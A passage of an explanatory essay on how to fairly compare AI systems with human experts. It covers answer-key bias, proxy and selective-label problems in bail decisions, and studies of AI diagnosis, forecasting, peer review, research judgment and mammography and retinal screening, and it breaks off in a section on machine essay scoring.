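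These specialists had chosen the problems themselves, often by adapting a calculation from one of their recent papers, and they still got several answers wrong. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong introduces its own bias, because it can raise the AI's score but never lower it. This bias matters little when the answer is a long number, since the AI and the expert will rarely arrive at the same wrong one, but it matters more for a yes-or-no diagnosis, where both can easily make the same mistake.

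### Finding a better key

The best replacement for an opinion is an outcome, such as a biopsy result, but outcomes can be slow and expensive to collect. One of the hospital's managers pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a reassuring mammogram missed a cancer, while the pilot studies followed patients for three months at most. Doctors also order biopsies mainly for patients they suspect of having cancer, so the other patients usually have no biopsy result.

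When no later outcome will show who was right, a panel of other experts can judge the disputed cases. The panelists should see both answers without knowing which came from the AI. On yes-or-no questions, they can tell whether the expert or the AI did better by reviewing only the disagreements. To estimate how accurate either one is, they must also review a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Experts with the same training may still make the same mistakes. For a task like estimating bone age, on which even good radiologists differ, it is more useful to test whether the AI differs from radiologists by more than they differ from one another.

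A reader should not be scored against an answer key that includes their own opinion, because this inflates their score. If three readers each toss a coin for every scan and the majority vote becomes the key, each reader matches the key unless both of the others vote the other way, so each scores 75% on average without any skill. An algorithm that also tosses a coin scores 50%. Each reader should instead be scored against the other readers only, and the algorithm against the same reduced panels, so that the keys are of the same quality for both.

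Some answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and Chandra and colleagues worried that using a language model to match them would add errors, so they asked for numbers instead. For example, one specialist had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical type of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The team added values for the particle's mass and speed and asked for the rate in two cases. Even so, after the final runs they found that two questions did not specify a convention, and they changed the answer key to accept each convention the AI systems had used.

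Few high-stakes assessments consist of calculations, but parts of them can be checked the same way. Anyone can look up whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, or whether the dose in a discharge letter matches the patient's chart. A buyer can also ask about the answer key before running any test. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise managers to look beyond performance reports and find out what ground truth the makers used to train and validate the tool. The answer would have been biopsies for the hospital's mammogram tool and three people's opinions for the bone age tool.

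### When the record measures the wrong thing

A recorded outcome can be undisputed and still be the wrong one to predict. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to allocate limited extra care to patients with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs, not illness. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

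Cost is a proxy here, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Testing the algorithm against it wouldn't reveal the problem. If two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors regularly and costs $12,000 a year while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000, an algorithm that predicts cost perfectly ranks the first patient far higher. A nurse who judges that they need the same amount of help is right, but gets a worse score against the recorded costs. Testing against a proxy can therefore make an algorithm look better than an expert because the expert judged the outcome that matters.

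Older comparisons have the same weakness. Burgess, for example, could count only the parole violations that officials knew about.

Changing what an algorithm predicts can help a great deal. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm whose predictions were much fairer and more accurate. They cautioned that they had studied only one algorithm at one academic medical center. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and also attributes the gains to predicting medical need more directly.

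Proxies become harder to correct when the decision itself changes the outcome. A patient who gets extra care may stay out of the hospital because of it, and the care will then look unnecessary in the record. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that existing corrections for proxy outcomes ignored this effect and could be very unreliable as a result. They developed a training method that accounts for both the proxy's errors and the decision's effect on the outcome.

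### When nobody sees the outcome

A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It also arises when banks refuse loans and when doctors don't order a test.

Scoring the algorithm only on released defendants gives a misleading result. Suppose two men have identical files, but one arrives in court with his family and a job offer, and the other threatens a witness in the hallway. The judge releases the first man, who causes no trouble, and jails the second. An algorithm trained on the released men would rate people with this file as safe and recommend releasing the second man too.

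A common statistical correction gives more weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this works only if every type of defendant has a reasonable chance of release. If nearly every judge jails a certain type, there are almost no outcomes to reweight. They propose filling this gap by recording a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. This may be a sensible way to train a model, but it can't test whether experts are right when they agree, because it assumes that they are.

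### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm without guessing at the missing outcomes. Their method, called contraction, relies on the fact that some judges release many more people than others, so the outcomes of a lenient judge's defendants are mostly known. It starts with the people a lenient judge released and uses the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.

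In this invented example, each judge sees 1,000 defendants:

| Who decides | Released | Reoffended | Share of those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Strict judge | 700 | 126 | 18% |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains the riskiest 200 | 700 | 100 | 14% |

The lenient judge released all 700 people in the bottom row, so their outcomes are known. The strict judge and the algorithm each detain 200 more people than the lenient judge. The strict judge's choices prevent 54 of those people from reoffending, while the algorithm's prevent 80, which is 26 more.

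This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The court assigns defendants to judges at random, or nearly so. Otherwise the strict judge may simply get more dangerous people.
- The judges are equally good at noticing what the files leave out. If the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting danger in the courtroom, the 900 are an unusually safe group, and the algorithm gets the credit.
- Release has the same effect on behavior whichever judge orders it.

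The bottom row also isn't a test of the algorithm alone, because the lenient judge had already detained 100 people. Nobody knows how many of those 100 the algorithm would have released, or what they would have done if released. With only 1,000 defendants per judge, the gap of 26 could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 54. A real study needs many judges and far more cases.

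Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City, where judges are assigned almost at random. In their policy simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Their main measure of crime was failure to appear in court.

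The gains are large, but both figures go beyond what the comparison of judges can establish. Jailing 41.9% fewer people means releasing many whom judges had jailed, so the simulation has to estimate how they would have behaved. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, analyzed the same court system with weaker assumptions. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan notes that the earlier approach assumes all judges have the same aims, apply them alike to every defendant, and have private information of the same quality.

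### When judges want something else

Suppose a judge releases a mother of three with a 30% risk of missing her court date and jails a man without dependents whose risk is 25%. The judge may have known both risks exactly and decided that jailing the mother would do more harm, but a score based only on missed court dates would count the decision as a mistake. Economists call aims like avoiding that harm omitted payoffs, because the outcome data don't record them. An algorithm may beat the judge on the recorded outcome only because it was optimized for that outcome alone.

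Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether judges might be trying to prevent violent crime in particular or to avoid racial inequity. In their simulations, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection that judges may have other aims, but only for aims that researchers can measure, not for those that court data don't record, such as keeping a family together.

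### Putting limits on what nobody saw

Later researchers have mostly worked out the range in which the figure for the missing outcomes must lie, rather than estimating a single figure. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that ignoring the private information behind past decisions leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for an algorithm's performance when the judge may have had information that the algorithm lacked. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that the recorded data account for the judge's choices and that every type of defendant had some chance of release.

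Rambachan used such a range to test judges without knowing their aims or what they saw in court. For example, if a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants with the same kind of file and 27 of them miss court, then between 27 and 37 of the 100 would have missed court had all been released. If a strict judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants and 12 of them miss court, then between 15 and 25 of the 40 jailed defendants would have missed court, which is at most 62.5% of them.

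If the strict judge also releases people with a different kind of file, and 70% of them miss court, the judge has made a mistake. A judge who jails the riskiest defendants has a cut-off for risk, and believes that everyone released is below it and everyone jailed is above it. Unless those beliefs are mistaken, the people released can't be riskier on average than the people jailed, however much the judge learns in the courtroom.

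The argument requires the same cut-off for both kinds of file. Rambachan lets the cut-off vary with some characteristics, such as race, but assumes that others, such as a history of pretrial misconduct, affect only the judge's estimate of risk. Without such an assumption, any pattern of decisions could be explained by an unusual aim.

By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behavior between 2008 and 2013. They reacted too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk people, and their errors were concentrated at those two extremes. The 20% is a minimum because judges can make many mistakes that the test cannot detect.

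Rambachan then simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm, and measured the result by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing. Automating only the decisions in extreme cases never did worse than the judges, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20% in the 2022 draft. Automating all of the judges' decisions had mixed effects depending on the weights, and with some weights made the worst-case result up to 25% worse. One likely reason is that even judges who misread the extreme cases learn something useful in court about the cases in between.

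## How do current AI systems compare with experts?

Unlike the old formulas, a large language model can read a doctor's notes directly, and some AI systems now also choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. The fullest comparisons of such systems with experts are in medicine. *Science* published two in 2026, and in both the AI diagnosed more cases correctly than the doctors did. Results in other fields have varied more, and many of those comparisons tested models that are now out of date.

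### Six experiments with one series of models

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models, mainly a preview version from 2024, on six sets of cases. For five of the sets, the physicians' scores used for comparison came from earlier studies that used the same cases.

The first set came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose case conferences have been used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model listed possible diagnoses for each of 143 cases. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78% of cases and at the top in 52%. Physicians in an earlier study had worked through 101 of these cases, and the model was more accurate than they were, both on the first answer alone and on the first ten. The model also chose the next test to order in 136 cases. Two physicians judged its choice exactly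 right in 87.5% of them and unhelpful in 1.5%.

The next four sets covered other parts of a doctor's reasoning.

| Cases | Physicians | Model's result | Physicians' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases, graded on how well the write-up explains the reasoning | Attending physicians (fully trained) and residents (still in training) | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
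| 5 cases about how to manage the patient | 46 physicians with their usual resources | Median score 89% | Median score 34% |
| 6 diagnostic cases never released to the public | 25 generalists with their usual resources | Median score 97% | Median score 74% |
| 5 primary care cases, estimating the chance of a disease before and after a test | 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Modestly better than the older GPT-4 | Far more scattered than either model's estimates |

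The claim in the paper's abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments is a little too strong. On the six unreleased cases, the model's estimated lead was 20 points, but the 95% interval ran from just below zero to 41. On the teaching cases, the model did not list significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses than physicians did. These are the dangerous conditions a doctor has to consider at the start, and arguably the diagnoses that matter most.

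The sixth experiment, which is the best, used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing the source of each. The blinding worked. When asked to guess the source, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table shows the share of patients whose list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

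| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage, eight at the second stage and two at admission. The two physicians differed from each other by four, seven and seven patients at the same stages. With only two physicians, it is hard to say how the model would compare with the hospital's doctors in general. Both were also specialists in internal medicine, whereas nurses and emergency physicians make the first assessment in a working emergency department.

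### Which objections could change the result

The study's most quoted figure, 89% against 34% on the management cases, is also the most open to challenge. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, reprints an eLetter to *Science* about the grading. One question, on how to investigate unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 possible items and deducts none for unnecessary tests. A model can collect most of the points by listing everything, which is more than a doctor can get by naming only the few tests that matter. In the first experiment, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still marked the plan "helpful". Peter Brodeur similarly told TechTarget that a model may get the top diagnosis right while suggesting unnecessary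 tests that could harm the patient.

If graders took points off for useless or risky tests, physicians might outscore the model on the management cases. The objection is weaker for the other comparisons, because the model beat physicians on first answers alone in the published puzzles, and everyone in the emergency experiment could list at most five diagnoses.

allenlimd also objects to the borrowed physician scores, because different graders marked the doctors in earlier years. (The blogger's introduction to the letter adds that the doctors had different cases, but this seems to be a mistake, as Brodeur's team took the cases from the earlier studies.) More generous grading could explain part of the model's lead. It would have to be extraordinarily generous to produce a gap of 55 points on the management cases, though it could easily wipe out the uncertain lead on the six unreleased ones.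 The emergency experiment is free of this problem because the same graders marked the model and the doctors together.

Other objections limit what the result applies to without overturning it. Several of the researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* point out that the model saw only text, with no scans, heart tracing or patient in the room. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that clinicians had tidied up many of the cases for teaching, which may make AI look better than it would on messy records. Their answer is the emergency experiment, which used the hospital's records as staff had written them. But a nurse or doctor still had to examine each patient and decide what to write down. The model was combining facts that people had collected, as Einhorn's formula did with the pathologists' ratings,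 so the result doesn't justify a hospital doing without the staff who collect them.

Listing possible diagnoses also differs from the main decisions emergency staff make, which are how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. Brodeur's team therefore calls the experiment a proof of concept. A Greek study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested the first of these decisions. Seven models, none of them o1, assigned an urgency level to 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The best two matched the emergency physicians' choice in about 62% of cases. Because the physicians' choices were the answer key, the study can't show who was right in the other 38%. It does show that a hospital handing triage to one of these models would change many decisions without knowing whether the changes were improvements.

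Skill at one step of a diagnosis does little to predict skill at another. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses along the way. This seems to conflict with Brodeur's results, most likely because the answers were graded differently. Medical students graded these lists against a reference manual, while Brodeur's graders mainly checked whether the true diagnosis was on the list.

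### Diagnosis one question at a time

In most of Brodeur's experiments, the model received the facts of a case all at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's health team, presents a test in which the doctor or AI has to gather them. The test turns 304 *New England Journal* cases into interactive puzzles. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests, and eventually commits to a single diagnosis.

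A language model called the gatekeeper holds the complete case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work" and does not interpret results. When a player orders a test the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a result consistent with the rest of the case. An early version answered "not available", from which players could infer that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

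A second language model grades the final diagnosis against the published one, using a five-point scale based on whether the diagnosis would have led to the right treatment. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. The system also adds up the cost of each work-up, using $300 per visit and a US health system's prices for tests.

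Microsoft's own player is MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator. It has one language model act as a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the current favorite.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones that would reveal little.
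- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (DoNews, 2026) retells an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. The panel noticed that the patient had had gastric bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit, suspected scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

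The panel adds less to accuracy than this example suggests. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of cases on its own and 81.9% with the panel, a gain that was not statistically significant. But the average cost of tests per case fell from $7,850 to $4,735. A version with a budget got 79.9% right for about $2,400, less than the doctors' $2,963. Most of the accuracy lead over doctors therefore came from the underlying model, and the panel mainly kept it from over-ordering tests.

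### From 20% to 36%

The doctors in the preprint were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best reached 41%. MAI-DxO's most accurate version scored 85.5%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that the doctors worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. Nori's team banned searching because doctors could have found the answers online, but conceded that real doctors have all these resources.

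The version that *Science* published in October 2026 now compares MAI-DxO with general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials and 22% for those without (박, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 2026). The new version also adds a second set of cases, drawn from emergency admissions in the United States, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

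The ban on references lowered the doctors' scores by about 14 points, but a gap of 47 points remained after it was lifted. If any doctors came across the published cases online, their 36% score is too high.

A more serious objection is that generalists were the wrong comparison group. 박 cites the news site TechCrunch's point that in a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle cases this difficult. Nori and colleagues had already replied in the preprint that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and asked whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or a hospital's entire team. That is a fair question, but they did not test the AI against a team, and doing so could reverse the result. Each of these puzzles has a published answer because somebody eventually found it, usually doctors who could call in colleagues and examine the patient again. How often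 such teams fail is unknown, since a case that stays unsolved is unlikely to become a teaching case. The result of 83% against 36% is close to the comparison needed by a rural clinic with no specialists to call, but it is nearly irrelevant to a teaching hospital thinking of replacing its specialists.

Nori's team acknowledges another gap in the hard cases. None of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the test can't measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease that isn't there. A system that always favors rare diagnoses would score well on this test but do badly in a family practice.

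The 80% to 47% result on emergency cases matters more than the headline result because these cases are closer to what generalists see every week. The lead shrinks from 47 points to 33 but is still large, and the objection that the cases are specialist puzzles is much weaker. However, patients ill enough to be admitted don't represent everyone who walks in, and the patients in the test are simulated. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, criticized older tests because "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Real patients also don't answer every precise question accurately and in clinical language, as the gatekeeper does. Microsoft's next study, again with Beth Israel Deaconess, will have the system help sort real patients in emergency waiting rooms.

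### Forecasting events that have not happened

Medical comparisons depend on past cases, so the model may have already seen the answers. Forecasting avoids this problem because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made. Forecasts can also be checked against a clear outcome, since the event either happens or doesn't.

ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares forecasts by AI models and people on a regularly updated set of questions. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others concern published data such as economic statistics. The strongest human group is superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the first round, their median forecast was clearly more accurate than the best model's on 200 questions.

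As of October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, on the test it runs. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If that rate continued, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, though the institute's range ran from December 2025 to January 2028. A human lead measured in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that people still lead at the end of 2026.

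Even if AI models matched a panel of forecasters on Brier score, that would not settle whether to replace the panel. The models and the panel could make different mistakes, and then averaging their forecasts would beat either alone. The Brier score also weighs every question equally, while a government that relies on forecasts may care mostly about a few rare, disastrous events. A few hundred questions include too few of these events to show whether the models or the panel predict them better.

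### Reviewing scientific manuscripts

In peer review, experts judge whether a manuscript is sound and worth publishing. There is no agreed correct verdict, so researchers usually measure how closely an AI's review agrees with a human's and compare that with how closely two humans' reviews agree.

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared comments from GPT-4 and human reviewers on thousands of papers submitted to *Nature* journals and to ICLR, a machine learning conference. About 31% of GPT-4's points on the *Nature* papers overlapped with a human reviewer's, compared with about 29% overlap between two human reviewers of the same paper. For ICLR, the figures were 39% and 35%. GPT-4 tended to repeat certain kinds of advice, such as testing on more data, and its criticism of methods often lacked depth.

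A later system from Stanford University, the Agentic Reviewer (2025), also scores papers. It rates each paper on seven qualities and combines the ratings using a regression formula fitted to past reviews. On ICLR papers, its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer's, about the same as the 0.41 between two human reviewers. Human scores were better at predicting which papers the conference accepted, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.75, but the conference had based its decisions partly on those scores, which favors the human reviewers in this comparison.

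Matching human agreement is a low standard when the correlation between two reviewers is only 0.41, because a paper's fate then depends heavily on who reads it. An AI with the same correlation might be as good as a typical reviewer, or it might have learned which topics and styles reviewers like. To tell these apart, a study would need papers with known flaws, for example errors that other scientists found later or that the researchers planted. Editors should ask for this evidence before replacing a reviewer, because agreement scores hardly measure the ability to catch fatal errors.

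### Choosing experiments in AI research

The clearest lead outside medicine comes from *TasteVal*, a test of research judgment that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. Humans and AI systems each worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so fast programmers had no advantage and the comparison isolates the choice of experiments.

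Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem, so it would need about 43% of the computing to get equally far. This comparison is stricter than those in the medical studies, because it used the best attempt by any of the 24 experts, whereas Brodeur and Microsoft reported how ordinary physicians did. An average expert would presumably have trailed by more.

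*TasteVal* covers only eight problems, each with a given goal and a way to measure progress. Much of a senior researcher's value lies in deciding which problems are worth a year's work and noticing when a measure of progress is no longer meaningful, and *TasteVal* tests neither skill. Still, there is already a strong case for letting the AI choose how a laboratory spends a fixed computing budget on a well-defined problem, where a bad choice wastes only some computing time.

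### How quickly the results go out of date

The efficiency that *TasteVal* measures has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the models' 2.3-fold lead over the best human attempts represents less than four months of progress, so those attempts would have matched or beaten the models available in early summer 2026.

Medical results also become outdated as new models are released. On the management cases in Brodeur's study, GPT-4 had scored 42%, eight points above physicians with their usual resources, and o1-preview scored 89%. Brodeur's team submitted the paper in June 2025, and by the time *Science* published it in April 2026, OpenAI had replaced o1 with newer models. On Microsoft's hard cases, GPT-4o got 49% right and o3 got 79%. Doctors' scores were similar in both studies of those cases, at 20% in the preprint and 22% under similar conditions in the later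 study.

A result in which AI loses to experts therefore becomes outdated quickly, and a hospital or an editor shouldn't rely on one that is more than a few months old. A result in which AI wins stays valid longer, but a newer model won't necessarily do as well. o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 on the six unreleased cases or at listing the dangerous diagnoses. In the Greek triage study, GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure, behind models from other companies.

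Newer models also don't fix flaws in how a comparison was designed. If a 2027 system scores 95% on Microsoft's hard cases, it still won't have been compared with a team of specialists. A grading sheet that doesn't penalize unnecessary tests will also favor longer lists of tests from any model.

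## What happened where AI did replace experts?

In most of the comparisons so far, AI and experts took the same test, and the results didn't affect anyone's care. But in a few places, AI has taken over a judgment from experts, and researchers have measured what happened next. The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden.

### One radiologist instead of two

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to staff. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could replace one of them on most scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either the usual double reading or reading with AI support.

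In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots after looking at the scan without them.

The screening results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows come from the follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). The counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

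| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers (found after a clear scan, before the next screening) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

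The main outcome was interval cancers, because they show what screening missed. The researchers decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more of them in the AI group. That would have meant about 19 extra cancers in exchange for about 48,000 fewer readings. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper limit is just inside the margin, but the result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

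*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, also describes a safety check after the trial's first 80,000 women. To pass, the AI group had to have more than 3 cancers found per 1,000 women. Its rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 for standard reading by two radiologists. The bar was low, since a system that found 40% fewer cancers than the radiologists would have passed.

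AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared in that time. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early helps, but others might never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, and none of those confined to the milk ducts were of the lowest grade. The next screening round should help show how many were simply found earlier, because if AI mainly finds cancers earlier, that round should find fewer.

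MASAI is weaker evidence for removing radiologists altogether. A radiologist still read every scan, and they often overruled the AI. They were told to recall the women with the riskiest 1% of scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 recalled. The trial also changed two things at once, since the AI removed a second reader and helped the first, and the gain in cancers found may come entirely from the help. The trial used only one reading center, one AI program and one make of scanner.

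A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested full replacement on the easy cases. The same program cleared low-risk scans with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Ordinary double reading ran in parallel for all 31,301 women, so nobody depended on the AI alone. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, and this failed the trial's non-inferiority test. (The news report that gives those two percentages, Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says that recalls passed, but the trial's abstract says they didn't.)

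Breast screening programs have adopted AI without waiting for more trials, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions now use it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. These programs did not assign women at random, so differences in the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature to 2025, supports using AI as a second reader but concludes that the evidence for replacing the radiologist does not yet exist.

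### Eye screening with no eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that reads photographs of the retina in a primary care office and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinal disease. No clinician has to look at the photographs. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine.

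*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. Staff at ten primary care offices, who had never photographed an eye, took pictures of 900 patients' eyes after four hours of training. Certified photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded those by majority vote. The AI was therefore judged against grades based on better images than it had. The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company held the software and the results until the data were final.

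| | Target | Result | 95% interval | Level the test had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

The last column matters because the formal statistical test was easier to pass than the targets suggest. The estimated sensitivity was above the 85% target, but the trial showed only that sensitivity was above 75%, so the true figure could well be below the target. The system missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, though it caught 37 of the 38 whose sight was in danger.

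No eye doctor took the same test, but Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in ordinary examinations, judged by the same standard. Those studies had different patients, so the comparison is rough. Two later Dutch studies found lower sensitivity for the same system, 79% and 68%.

For many patients, the realistic alternative to an AI exam is no exam. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a randomized trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered the AI exam during a diabetes visit completed it, compared with 22% of those whom doctors referred to a specialist in the usual way. An AI with 87% sensitivity that examines all patients finds far more disease than a perfect specialist who sees 22% of them. However, the advantage depends on follow-up, and 64% of the young people with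 abnormal results went on to see an eye specialist.

The largest set of results from routine use comes from a different system, made by Google, which had screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had US ophthalmologists regrade a random sample of 4,537 photographs for *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. The system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but it also refers moderate cases, so every severe case was still referred. When swelling at the center of the retina is also counted as a threat to sight, the system failed to refer 3.7% of patients whose sight was at risk. The sample leaves out photographs on which the three graders could not agree, which probably makes the system look more accurate than it is. Most sites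 also kept an ophthalmologist involved, in person at the hospitals and by video link at the rural vision centers. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photographs and the algorithm alone.

Another product did much worse in a public clinic in India. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports 78.9% sensitivity for disease that needs a referral and 26.5% for swelling at the center of the retina. The human grader rejected the photographs of 50 of the 686 eyes as unreadable, while the AI rejected only four. A patient with a cataract that hides the retina needs a referral, but this system would have read the photograph anyway.

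### Scoring essays by machine

Testing companies check a scoring machine by comparing its agreement with a human reader to the agreement between two human readers. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D/E

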